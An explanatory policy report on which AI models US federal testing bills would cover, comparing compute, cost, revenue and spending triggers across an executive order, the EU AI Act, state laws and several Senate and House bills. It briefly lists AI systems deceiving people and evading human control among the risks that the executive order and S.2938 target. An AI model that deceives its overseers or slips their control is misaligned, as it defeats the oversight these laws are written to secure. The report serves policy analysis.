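# Which AI Systems Would Federal Testing Bills Cover? Compute, Cost and Capability Triggers

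## What is a coverage trigger, and how is training compute measured?

Bills introduced in the US Congress since 2024 would require developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems to test them or submit them for outside assessment. A bill's *coverage trigger* is the condition that determines whether the bill covers a particular model or developer. A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as a chatbot.

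A testing bill needs some coverage trigger because AI includes spam filters and translation tools that have run for decades. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field's growth, lists over 3,700 machine learning models going back to 1950 in the database on its *AI scaling* page. Thoroughly evaluating a system for dangerous abilities takes specialists and considerable effort, so if a mandate covered everything, most of that work would go to testing harmless software.

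Most coverage triggers are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. Many American laws use thresholds. A business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue is exempt from certain record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act, and a bank with $250 billion or more in assets gets closer supervision from the Federal Reserve.

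### What a good trigger needs

Like a speed limit, a coverage trigger with a fixed threshold is easy to apply but matches its purpose only roughly. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, contrasts a limit of 65 miles per hour with a law that tells drivers to go "no faster than is reasonable". Under the limit, drivers know in advance what is legal, and a court only has to establish how fast they drove. But the limit is meant to make driving safe, and speed is only a rough measure of safety. The limit is *over-inclusive* when it forbids 70 on an empty, dry road at noon, and *under-inclusive* when it permits 60 in freezing fog. Similarly, an over-inclusive coverage trigger covers AI systems that pose little of the risk lawmakers want to address, and an under-inclusive one misses systems that do pose it.

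Better drafting can reduce these errors but probably cannot eliminate them. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) treats a rule as a generalization that binds even where it serves its purpose badly. He also notes that one error is easier to correct than the other. An official who lets a guide dog into a restaurant despite a "no dogs" rule seems to claim less power than one who extends the rule to bears and pigs. By the same reasoning, letting an official exempt a harmless AI model above the threshold seems to grant less authority than letting the official cover a dangerous model below it.

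The quantity that triggers a testing mandate should be measurable before release, hard to dispute, easy to apply and closely related to the risk. Bommasani and colleagues give three criteria that overlap with these. "Determination time" is when the quantity can first be known. A developer that learns only after release that a law covers it cannot go back and follow rules about its training data. "Measurability" is how hard the quantity is to measure and whether people agree on the method. "External verifiability" is whether outsiders can check the result. The California group illustrates this last criterion with an AI policy in New York that let firms decide for themselves whether the rules applied, which led to widespread inaction.

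These properties conflict. An estimate of the harm a model will do would measure risk most directly, but Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, judge such estimates still highly unreliable. They consider a model's measured capabilities the next best guide, and call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" whose main merit is that developers can measure and forecast it early. Most of the federal bills nonetheless start from training compute.

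### Counting the operations

A model consists largely of numbers called parameters. Training uses data to adjust the parameters so that the model's predictions improve, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. One arithmetic step is an *operation*, or FLOP (short for floating-point operation, although the bills count integer operations too). *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train a model.

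Training compute is a total number of operations, not a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, about 530,000 of the chips would need a week to reach 10^26 operations, or one hundred million billion billion. The federal bills took this threshold, the *10^26 line*, from a 2023 executive order. Most of them apply it to a *foundation model*, meaning a model trained on broad data, built for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Most of the bills call a foundation model above the line a *frontier model*, and a company that has trained or begun to train one a *frontier developer*. Some bills add a revenue test, and each bill's own definition governs.

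For language models a short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

C = 6ND

C is training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or a piece of one), and D is the number of tokens in training. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) credits the approximation to a 2020 OpenAI study of scaling.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the 6 comes from adding the operations in two passes through the model. In the forward pass, the model reads a token and makes a prediction. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. In the backward pass, the computer calculates how to correct the parameters. This takes about twice as many operations, 4N, because each layer needs both a correction for its own parameters and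 an error signal to pass to the layer before it. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens.

Take a model that uses one trillion parameters per token and trains on 16.7 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (1.67 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^26

That model is almost exactly at the threshold. A model half its size trained on twice as many tokens would be too, because the formula depends only on the product of size and token count.

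The approximation leaves out some arithmetic, mainly work that grows with the length of the training texts. Erben and colleagues compared it with a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model. The approximation gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. Training mostly on very long texts would widen the gap.

N should count only the parameters used for each token, which in many models are a fraction of the total. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks ("experts") and passes each token through a few of them. Parameters in the other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so counting them would overstate training compute. If the trillion-parameter model above used only 100 billion parameters per token, training it on the same data would take about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. A model's advertised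 size is therefore a poor guide to whether it crosses the threshold.

Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed achieved. An NVIDIA H100 has a peak speed of close to 10^15 operations per second in a common number format. About 32,000 of them running for ninety days at 40 percent of peak would reach 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree and differ by at most a factor of two, and they recommend that regulators ask for both.

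There is less agreement on which operations belong in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on broad data, partly because the fine-tuning that follows usually added only about 1 percent. That reason has since weakened. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 20 percent of its training compute after pre-training. They would count all computation that directly updates the released model's parameters and leave out abandoned experiments. The choice matters only for models near the threshold, where two honest developers could disagree about whether a model is covered.

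Developers have logs and invoices for their training compute, but outsiders often have to guess. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page, which sets out the group's methods, gives its most speculative figures, including its estimate for GPT-4, a margin of 31 times in either direction. With that margin, an outside estimate of 5 × 10^25 could not settle whether a model is above or below 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed rules in three jurisdictions, including the European Union and the United States, and found that all relied on figures the companies report themselves, with no independent technical check. Cloud providers could in principle confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model, so compute is checkable in a way that many alternatives are not.

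### From compute to danger

Compute is useful to lawmakers as a proxy, available before a model exists, for what the model will be able to do. On average, models trained with more compute have been more capable. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which larger training runs go with better text prediction. Companies also plan these runs closely, and the same study suggests that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that a model will exceed a given compute threshold.

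A high compute threshold also spares most startups and universities without naming them, because training runs above it are so expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, assuming a rental rate they call optimistic and excluding staff and experiments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes frontier training runs as something only a few companies can do, and only once or twice a year. A fixed threshold exempts fewer developers as chips improve and budgets grow. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

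The reasoning from compute to danger has several steps, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each is imprecise. More compute lowers a model's *loss*, the measure of its prediction error. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. The step from compute to loss is the most reliable, at least while training methods stay fixed. As methods become more efficient, the same compute produces a better model.

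The link between loss and capability is less reliable. Models have become worse at some tasks as they grew, and on others their scores have jumped suddenly. Erben and colleagues find that compute helps to predict performance averaged over many tasks but is not reliable for a single one. This is a problem for a safety law because people usually worry about particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Compute is an even less reliable guide when techniques applied after pre-training improve a model with little extra compute. For Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama, one such technique took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, and the average score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The overall gain is small, but Erben and colleagues warn that techniques using this little compute can greatly strengthen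 specific abilities.

Models can also perform better by computing for longer while they answer, which adds nothing to training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute-based regimes and found none that imposes a duty based on compute used this way.

Besides capability, a model's risk depends on whether defenders gain as much from it as attackers do, how many people want to misuse it, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong. Specialized models can also be dangerous. Heim and Koessler note that specialized biological tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a compute threshold set for chatbots would miss them.

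### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as an "initial filter". A developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold would have to notify the government, evaluate the model and assess its risks. The results, rather than the amount of compute, would then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt, and unnecessary precautions could lapse. Their principle is that a crude measure should trigger only light and provisional duties. They compare this to the Environmental Protection Agency's ecological assessments, in which the agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and investigates further only if it does.

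Using a compute line as a first filter seems a sound answer to over-inclusion, because a harmless model that crosses the line only undergoes an evaluation that finds nothing. It is a weaker answer to under-inclusion, since no later stage examines a model below the line. The EU's AI Act addresses this by also letting the European Commission designate models below the Act's compute line. A bill that has a compute line but no such power has to rely on setting the line in the right place.

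Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes one camp that supports them if they are well executed, another that would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and a third that would use them only alongside closer measures of risk. Heim is more guarded in his later work. According to the 2025 study he co-wrote with Erben, the link between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened, but compute is still the best proxy available before deployment.

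The California group is close to the third camp. It holds that compute thresholds should not stand alone and may work best as a cheap first screen. Its starting advice is to match the trigger to the purpose of the law, and it sorts the options in a way that carries over to the federal bills with small changes of name:

- A *training-compute trigger*, such as the 10^26 line, depends on how many operations went into the model.
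- A *developer-size trigger* tests the company, for example by its revenue or its spending on AI. Bommasani and colleagues distrust the generic versions, because small firms can build influential models (their example is DeepSeek) and a giant in another industry may only be trying AI out.
- A *capability trigger* tests what the model can do, usually by evaluation, which is nearer to the risk but has to wait until there is a model to evaluate.
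- A *use trigger* turns on what a model is for or how many people use it, and the developer of a model that anyone can download may not have those figures.

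## How did 10^26 operations become the usual line in federal bills?

The 10^26 line entered federal policy as a stopgap in a reporting rule. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report their most powerful AI models to the government. The order called these "dual-use foundation models", and its definition, printed in the Federal Register (2023), contains no compute figure. To meet the definition, a model must be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control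 through deception.

That definition is based directly on danger, but a company could hardly apply it before training a model. Experts did not know how to identify sufficiently dangerous models either, according to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank (Henshall 2023, *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*). The order required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for the reporting duty and revise them regularly. Until then, the duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower line for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

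A company above the line had to report its training plans, who held the model's parameters, and how both were protected. It also had to report the results of any *red-teaming*, or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. It did not specify what would happen if a company reported alarming results. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another think tank, told Henshall that this was "totally unclear".

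The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At a more realistic 40 percent of peak speed, it would need about 29 days. Whether or not the drafters planned it, companies therefore had to report roughly the hardware that could complete a reportable training run within a month.

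### Why 10^26?

The order gives no reason for the number, and the best account of one is secondhand. Scharre told Henshall that an administration official had explained the choice at a White House briefing he attended before the order came out. By his account, the threshold was meant to exclude the models of the day and probably cover the next generation of leading ones.

The estimates from the time fit this account. Epoch AI put GPT-4, then the most capable public model, at about a fifth of the line, and it found that the compute used to train AI models was doubling every six months. At that pace a fivefold gap closes in about 14 months. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) collects estimates for three well-known models:

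| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (operations) | Share of the 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.2 × 10^25 | 22% |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6% |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 3.9 × 10^24 | 4% |

As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above 10^26 operations. Two months later, the Commerce Department wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the line "exceeds all or virtually all models in use".

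*Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the number arbitrary, as does *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, from the newsletter Understanding AI. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked on a podcast what would happen if 10^26 operations turned out to be the amount needed to cure cancer. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research nonprofit, saw "no clear scientific support" for using such thresholds as a proxy for risk. Both remarks appear in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, from September 2024. In the same article, Scott Wiener, a California state senator whose bill used the number, argued that developers had already tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities, and that a line at 10^26 would exclude many models known to lack the ability to cause critical harm.

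Wiener's defense seems right but limited. The line separated models that people had examined from models that nobody had yet built, so its position was not random. But this is evidence about the models below the line, not a reason to think that danger begins at 10^26, and Hooker's objection still applies to anyone who reads the number that way. The reasoning would also soon be out of date, since the "next generation" of late 2023 would become the current generation within a year or two.

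### A light duty, and a short one

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to likely developers in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule that kept the line at 10^26 operations. Each quarter, a company planning a training run above the line within the next six months would notify the Bureau by email, then answer its questions within 30 days. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this for seven quarters and could then stop.

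The Bureau estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time, so such a rule would place very little burden on a company it covered by mistake.

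*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed compute thresholds for reporting. Heim and Koessler, by contrast, judged the order's use of the line mostly sound, because it gave the government information and pushed companies to test their models without dictating safeguards.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, four months after Commerce proposed the rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* credits the order with showing that the government can administer compute-based reporting, but notes that nobody tested the accuracy of the reports against a company trying to hide something. This was a fairly modest achievement, since the regime lasted fifteen months and covered at most a handful of models. The 10^26 threshold nonetheless remained in use after the order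 was revoked. As early as September 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* described it as having "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny". The paper also predicted that duties to notify the government could grow into risk assessments before training, and eventually into "release gates", at which a regulator decides whether a model may go on sale.

### The European line at 10^25

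The European Union's AI Act sets its line at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model above the line is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model "with systemic risk". The Act's recitals, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *CHAPTER V*, describe training compute as only one relevant approximation of a model's capabilities. They also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data toward the total, along with pre-training. The American order did not specify whether to include those two steps.

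Heim and Koessler found that by July 2024 one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially been reported above the lower line of 10^25 operations. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above it. The gap between the two lines mainly reflects different policy choices. In mid-2024, a line at 10^26 covered only models beyond the existing frontier, whose abilities nobody could yet predict. A line at 10^25 also covered models at the frontier, some of which showed early warning signs of dangerous abilities. A line at 10^24 would have given a wide margin of safety but burdened many developers of harmless models.

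The European line triggers more duties than the one in the American order. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. None of them requires the Commission's permission before release.

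Europe thus paired a lower line with heavier duties. This fits poorly with Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb that stricter requirements call for a higher line that covers fewer models. They still accept most of the European design, partly because exceeding the line creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can argue that the model poses no such risk and, if successful, drop the extra evaluations and precautions.

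### S.5616: compute and two further conditions

Senator Mitt Romney of Utah and four colleagues from both parties introduced the first of the two federal testing bills, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616), on December 19, 2024. The bill lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended, but its text shows how a reporting threshold can become a trigger for review.

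The debt to the executive order is easy to see. The bill's definition of a covered data center repeats the order's figures for clusters, 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. Its definition of a "covered frontier artificial intelligence model" has three elements, and a model must meet all of them:

- Its training used "a total quantity of compute power greater than" 10^26 operations.
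- It is either "broadly capable, general-purpose, and able to complete a variety of downstream tasks" or built for output on "biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development, or cyber capabilities".
- It "is accessible to users in the United States".

A system that only generates video or drives cars would therefore fall outside the bill even if its training took 10^27 operations. The bill has no cost element, unlike Wiener's California bill of the same year, which covered only models that also cost at least $100 million to build. S.5616 includes a statement that new requirements should not "bar new entrants", but its definition protects them only because reaching 10^26 operations is expensive.

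The alternative for biology, chemistry, nuclear and cyber work extends coverage very little, because specialized tools must also exceed 10^26 operations. The executive order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A model trained mainly on such sequences with 10^24 operations would have been reportable under the order but would not be covered by S.5616.

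The third element, that a model be accessible to American users, also creates a problem. The bill would have developers evaluate models before deploying them, and it defines deployment as giving someone outside the developer's custody access to the model. A model may therefore have no outside users before deployment, so a literal reading could leave the pre-release duties with almost nothing to apply to. A court would probably include models that the developer intends to offer in the United States, since the bill also counts a person as a developer once they take steps to start a training run. But the text does not make this explicit, and it leaves open whether a company's own staff are "users" of a model that it keeps for internal work.

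For a covered model, the bill would work as follows:

1. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department designs an evaluation. It measures how much the model adds to a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat, compared with a baseline of having no such model.
2. The developer runs the evaluation itself and sends the results to the Office with a notice that it wants to deploy the model.
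3. The head of the Office may open a review, which must end within 90 days of accepting the notice. Review is optional, so some models could pass with only the developer's own results on file.
4. If the review finds insufficiently mitigated risks to national security, the Office may prohibit deployment. The developer can ask for another review, which again may take up to 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who also has 90 days.

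Anyone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model faces up to ten years in prison. Other violations carry fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill does not expressly require developers to withhold a model during review, although it lets the Secretary set timelines by regulation. A company that released a model early would risk a ban soon afterward.

### S.2938: compute alone

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938) on September 29, 2025. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, still showed it in committee in June 2026. The design has since spread somewhat. One title of a broader AI draft from Senator Blackburn's office has headings that closely match those of S.2938, including "Obligation to participate".

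S.2938 covers any "advanced artificial intelligence system", which it defines as an AI system whose training took "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations. The wording of that threshold comes from the executive order, where it was a temporary stand-in for a definition that also included breadth of use and dangerous ability. S.2938 keeps the threshold without that definition, so it covers a system regardless of whether it is general-purpose, what it is for, what it cost or whether any American can use it. It would therefore cover the video generator and the self-driving system that S.5616 would not.

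Even the compute test is not entirely clear about which computing counts. The bill separately defines "computing power" as the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI models. Since the main definition refers to power used in training, the computing that a finished model uses to answer customers presumably does not count. But a developer near the line might reasonably wonder whether to count the computing it spent on validation, or on running an older model to produce training data for the new one.

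The bill also defines developers broadly, as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The definition applies as soon as they take steps to start a training run. A company that bought such a system and never trained anything would count as its developer. The bill does not specify how much modification is substantial.

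Developers of systems over the line must take part in an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, which the Department of Energy would set up within 90 days of enactment. They must hand over a system's code, training data, parameters and architecture details on request. The program's tests would include classified evaluations and attacks by red teams as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors. The tests would cover far more than the weapons and cyber threats in S.5616, including loss of human control, deception by the system, threats to critical infrastructure, and "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets.

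S.2938 also forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with these duties, and it treats open-source publication as deployment. The fine for breaking either the duties or the ban is at least $1 million a day, an amount that S.5616 had set as the maximum.

The bill has no pass mark and no approval step, so it does not set up a licensing scheme. The program gives the developer a report on its risks, recommends ways to contain them and supplies Congress with evidence for a permanent system of oversight. A developer that took part fully could apparently release its model the day after receiving a terrible report, because the ban applies to developers that refuse to cooperate. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) similarly says that the bill gives the Energy Department no formal power to regulate developers. It adds that the mandatory disclosures and fines create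 a regulatory scheme in practice, and predicts that this will turn into active regulation.

That prediction seems plausible, because the bill does not specify when a developer has participated enough. If the Department asked for more data, or if its testers had a long queue, a company would have to decide whether to release its model and risk a seven-figure daily fine. This would give the Department some power to delay a product, even though it has no formal power to reject one.

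### Why a release rule needs more support than a reporting rule

The same number triggers quarterly emails under the executive order, a review that can end in a veto under S.5616, and compulsory testing under S.2938. The burden of wrongly covering a harmless model therefore varies widely. Under the Commerce rule, reporting would have taken a few hundred hours of staff time. Under S.5616, the process could take 90 days, or about nine months if the Office wrongly prohibited the model and the developer then used both the second review and the appeal. Under S.2938, a developer would have to give the government its most valuable trade secrets or pay at least $365 million a year.

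The reason for choosing 10^26 does not justify these larger burdens. The White House official described a line that would catch the next generation of models. A model's novelty is a good reason to ask questions about it, because the answers help the government understand what it can do, whether or not it turns out to be dangerous. Novelty is a much weaker reason to keep a model off the market. Lawmakers need evidence that the particular model poses a risk before doing that, and an operation count provides very little. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise suggests using compute mainly as a first filter.

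Heavier duties may also make compute a less accurate proxy. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists warned in 2023 that a compute threshold could encourage companies to reach similar performance with less compute, especially if reporting put trade secrets at risk. Few companies would redesign a training run to avoid a quarterly email, but more might do so to avoid surrendering their parameters or missing a product launch. Heim and Koessler doubt that evasion is easy, because with a given method, less compute generally means a less capable model. Their argument is weaker for a company that is close to the line and has a more efficient method available.

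Missing a dangerous model is also more serious under a release rule than under a reporting rule. Under a reporting rule, officials lack one report and may learn about the model in some other way, but under a release rule, the model goes on sale without the review that the law was written to guarantee.

There is still a good case for acting on compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* points out that by the time anyone can evaluate a finished model, a thief may have copied it or a user may have done harm with it. But the release gates it proposes would rely on independent evaluations of the model, with compute only as the first filter.

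S.5616 comes fairly close to that arrangement. Its line brings a model into the process, and only a finding of insufficiently mitigated risk can keep the model off the market. The bill still needs further justification for the delay and for relying on evaluations that developers run themselves. S.2938 is harder to defend on these grounds because its duties and fines depend on the operation count, whatever the tests find. A developer whose model is above the line must stay in the program even if the model is harmless, and needs only to cooperate even if it is dangerous. Letting developers show that their models do not pose the risk, as Europe does, would address the first problem. Addressing the second would require a power to act on the test results, which the bill leaves to a later Congress.

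## How do revenue and spending tests decide which developers are covered?

S.2938 applies equally to every developer above its compute threshold, from the world's richest companies to a laboratory that has never sold anything. Legislators have tried two ways to distinguish between such developers. State bills from 2024 and 2025 set a minimum cost for the training run, while the federal drafts of 2026 base their tests on the company's finances.

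### A minimum price for the training run

Scott Wiener's 2024 California bill, Senate Bill 1047, would have covered a newly trained model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to value that computing at average cloud prices when training began, so a company with its own chips could not get below $100 million by citing lower internal costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

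The New York legislature used the same two conditions in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version also covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. Amendments negotiated with the governor later replaced these thresholds with a revenue test.

Whether a $100 million floor exempts anyone depends on the price of computing. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what an NVIDIA H100 manages at 40 percent of its peak speed:

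10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. (Heim and Koessler's lower estimate rests on an optimistic rental rate.) A model just over the compute line would therefore clear the floor too, and the floor would exempt nobody. The two conditions meet at a price of about $1.44 an hour. Below that, a model can exceed 10^26 operations and still cost less than $100 million:

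| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations needed to meet both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $278 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |

Better chips have the same effect as lower prices. A new chip that rents for twice as much but does three times the work cuts the cost of a run by a third.

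A cost floor therefore raises the compute line once computing is cheap enough, without a vote or a new regulation. This protects developers with modest budgets, who might otherwise cross a fixed line as prices fall. But cheaper chips don't make a model trained with 10^26 operations any less capable, so the floor would exempt models for a reason unrelated to their danger. The cost of training would also be open to dispute. Cloud companies charge different prices for an hour's rental and a three-year contract, and a developer near the floor would have a reason to calculate its cost using the lower one.

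### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), policy analyst Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan make the main case for basing frontier AI rules on a company's characteristics rather than those of its models. They suggest covering companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development.

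One argument for revenue and spending tests is that training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. Another is that some risks come from how a company operates. It can be careless with unreleased models, let thieves copy its research, or rely on AI systems internally in ways that no customer sees. Rules about security and internal oversight govern the whole organization, so it would be odd for them to apply only when its latest model used enough training compute.

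The argument about where the risk comes from seems strong for company-wide rules such as whistleblower protection, but weaker for a duty to test a particular model, because somebody still has to decide which models to test.

Measuring AI spending instead of total size answers only half of the California group's objection to size tests. It exempts large companies in other industries that spend little on AI, but it still misses small companies with influential models. A defender of spending tests could reply that low-budget developers usually trail the leading ones, so officials will already have seen the same abilities in a covered company's model. That would help the government prepare, but it would not put safeguards on the low-budget developer's model.

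### The $500 million line in state law

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois. These laws measure company size by revenue, but they apply that test only after a test of training compute. Under California's definitions, as Counsel Stack reproduces them, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or who has started training one and intends to use that much computing. Revenue determines only whether a frontier developer counts as *large*, which takes more than $500 million a year.

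All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model and must report serious safety incidents. Only large ones must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Under these laws, a frontier developer with low revenue therefore has fewer duties but is still covered.

Revenue is a convenient trigger because companies already calculate it for investors and tax authorities, and they know last year's figure before they start this year's training run. But it is a weak indicator of danger, because a company can train a very capable model long before it has customers.

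### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It adopted much of the states' design but put a revenue test in the basic definition of a frontier developer. A company met that definition only if it had trained or begun to train a frontier model and if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies this requirement as a departure from all three state laws. To be a large frontier developer, a company needed more than $500 million in revenue.

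Companies above $50 million would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was at risk. Those above $500 million would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an *independent verification organization* (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the IVO would have to check every six months whether the developer was complying and whether its safeguards were adequate. Large developers would also have to give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

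Under the draft's revenue test, a laboratory could spend billions of dollars from investors on a model above the compute threshold and have no federal duties until the January after its revenue passed $50 million. The draft would also have suspended for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. During that suspension, the laboratory would no longer have had to publish transparency reports or report incidents under state law, and no federal duty would have replaced those requirements until it met the revenue test.

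### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of the draft into a bill, with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction and referral to committee on July 23, 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) removes the revenue test from the entrance and adds a test of AI spending higher up. Its three tiers are cumulative, so a company in a higher tier also owes the duties of those below:

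| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework; yearly outside audit; registration; quarterly reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO, with a report at least every six months |

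Both figures include the company's affiliates. The 36-month window moves forward every month, whereas the June draft used the previous calendar year. Suppose a company releases its first product in January and, by April, has earned $600 million and spent $1 billion on AI. The FRONTIER Act would place it in the large tier on the first day of the next month, and the framework would be due 90 days later, once the bill's initial one-year grace period had passed. The June draft would not have treated the company as large until the following January.

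The text on Trahan's website misprints the definition of a frontier model as one trained with more than "10✖26" operations, which is literally 260. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the intended figure of 10²⁶. All three tiers depend on this number, but a court would be unlikely to enforce the misprint.

The bill sets different outside reviews for the two higher tiers. A large developer's yearly audit checks whether the company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. Commerce would limit this problem by setting minimum requirements for frameworks. Only very large developers are also reviewed on whether the framework is good enough. Their IVO judges whether the safeguards keep a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risks.

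The June draft would have required an IVO for every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including a company that earns $1 billion a year and spends $1 billion a year on AI. Under the July bill, that company needs only the yearly audit. The revision thus brought more developers into the lowest tier while exempting some fairly large ones from the most demanding assessment.

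The lowest tier requires very little testing. A frontier developer's transparency report must describe any risk assessments it has carried out under its safety framework. But only large developers must have a framework, so a smaller developer's report could be complete without mentioning dangerous capabilities. The report is due only when the company makes a model available to others, so a developer that keeps its model in-house would have to give the government little more than incident reports.

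The Secretary of Commerce could still use the bill's emergency power against developers in every tier, suspending the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The ordinary fine for breaking the reporting rules, up to $1 million per violation per day, also does not vary with the developer's size.

### Four developers under the drafts

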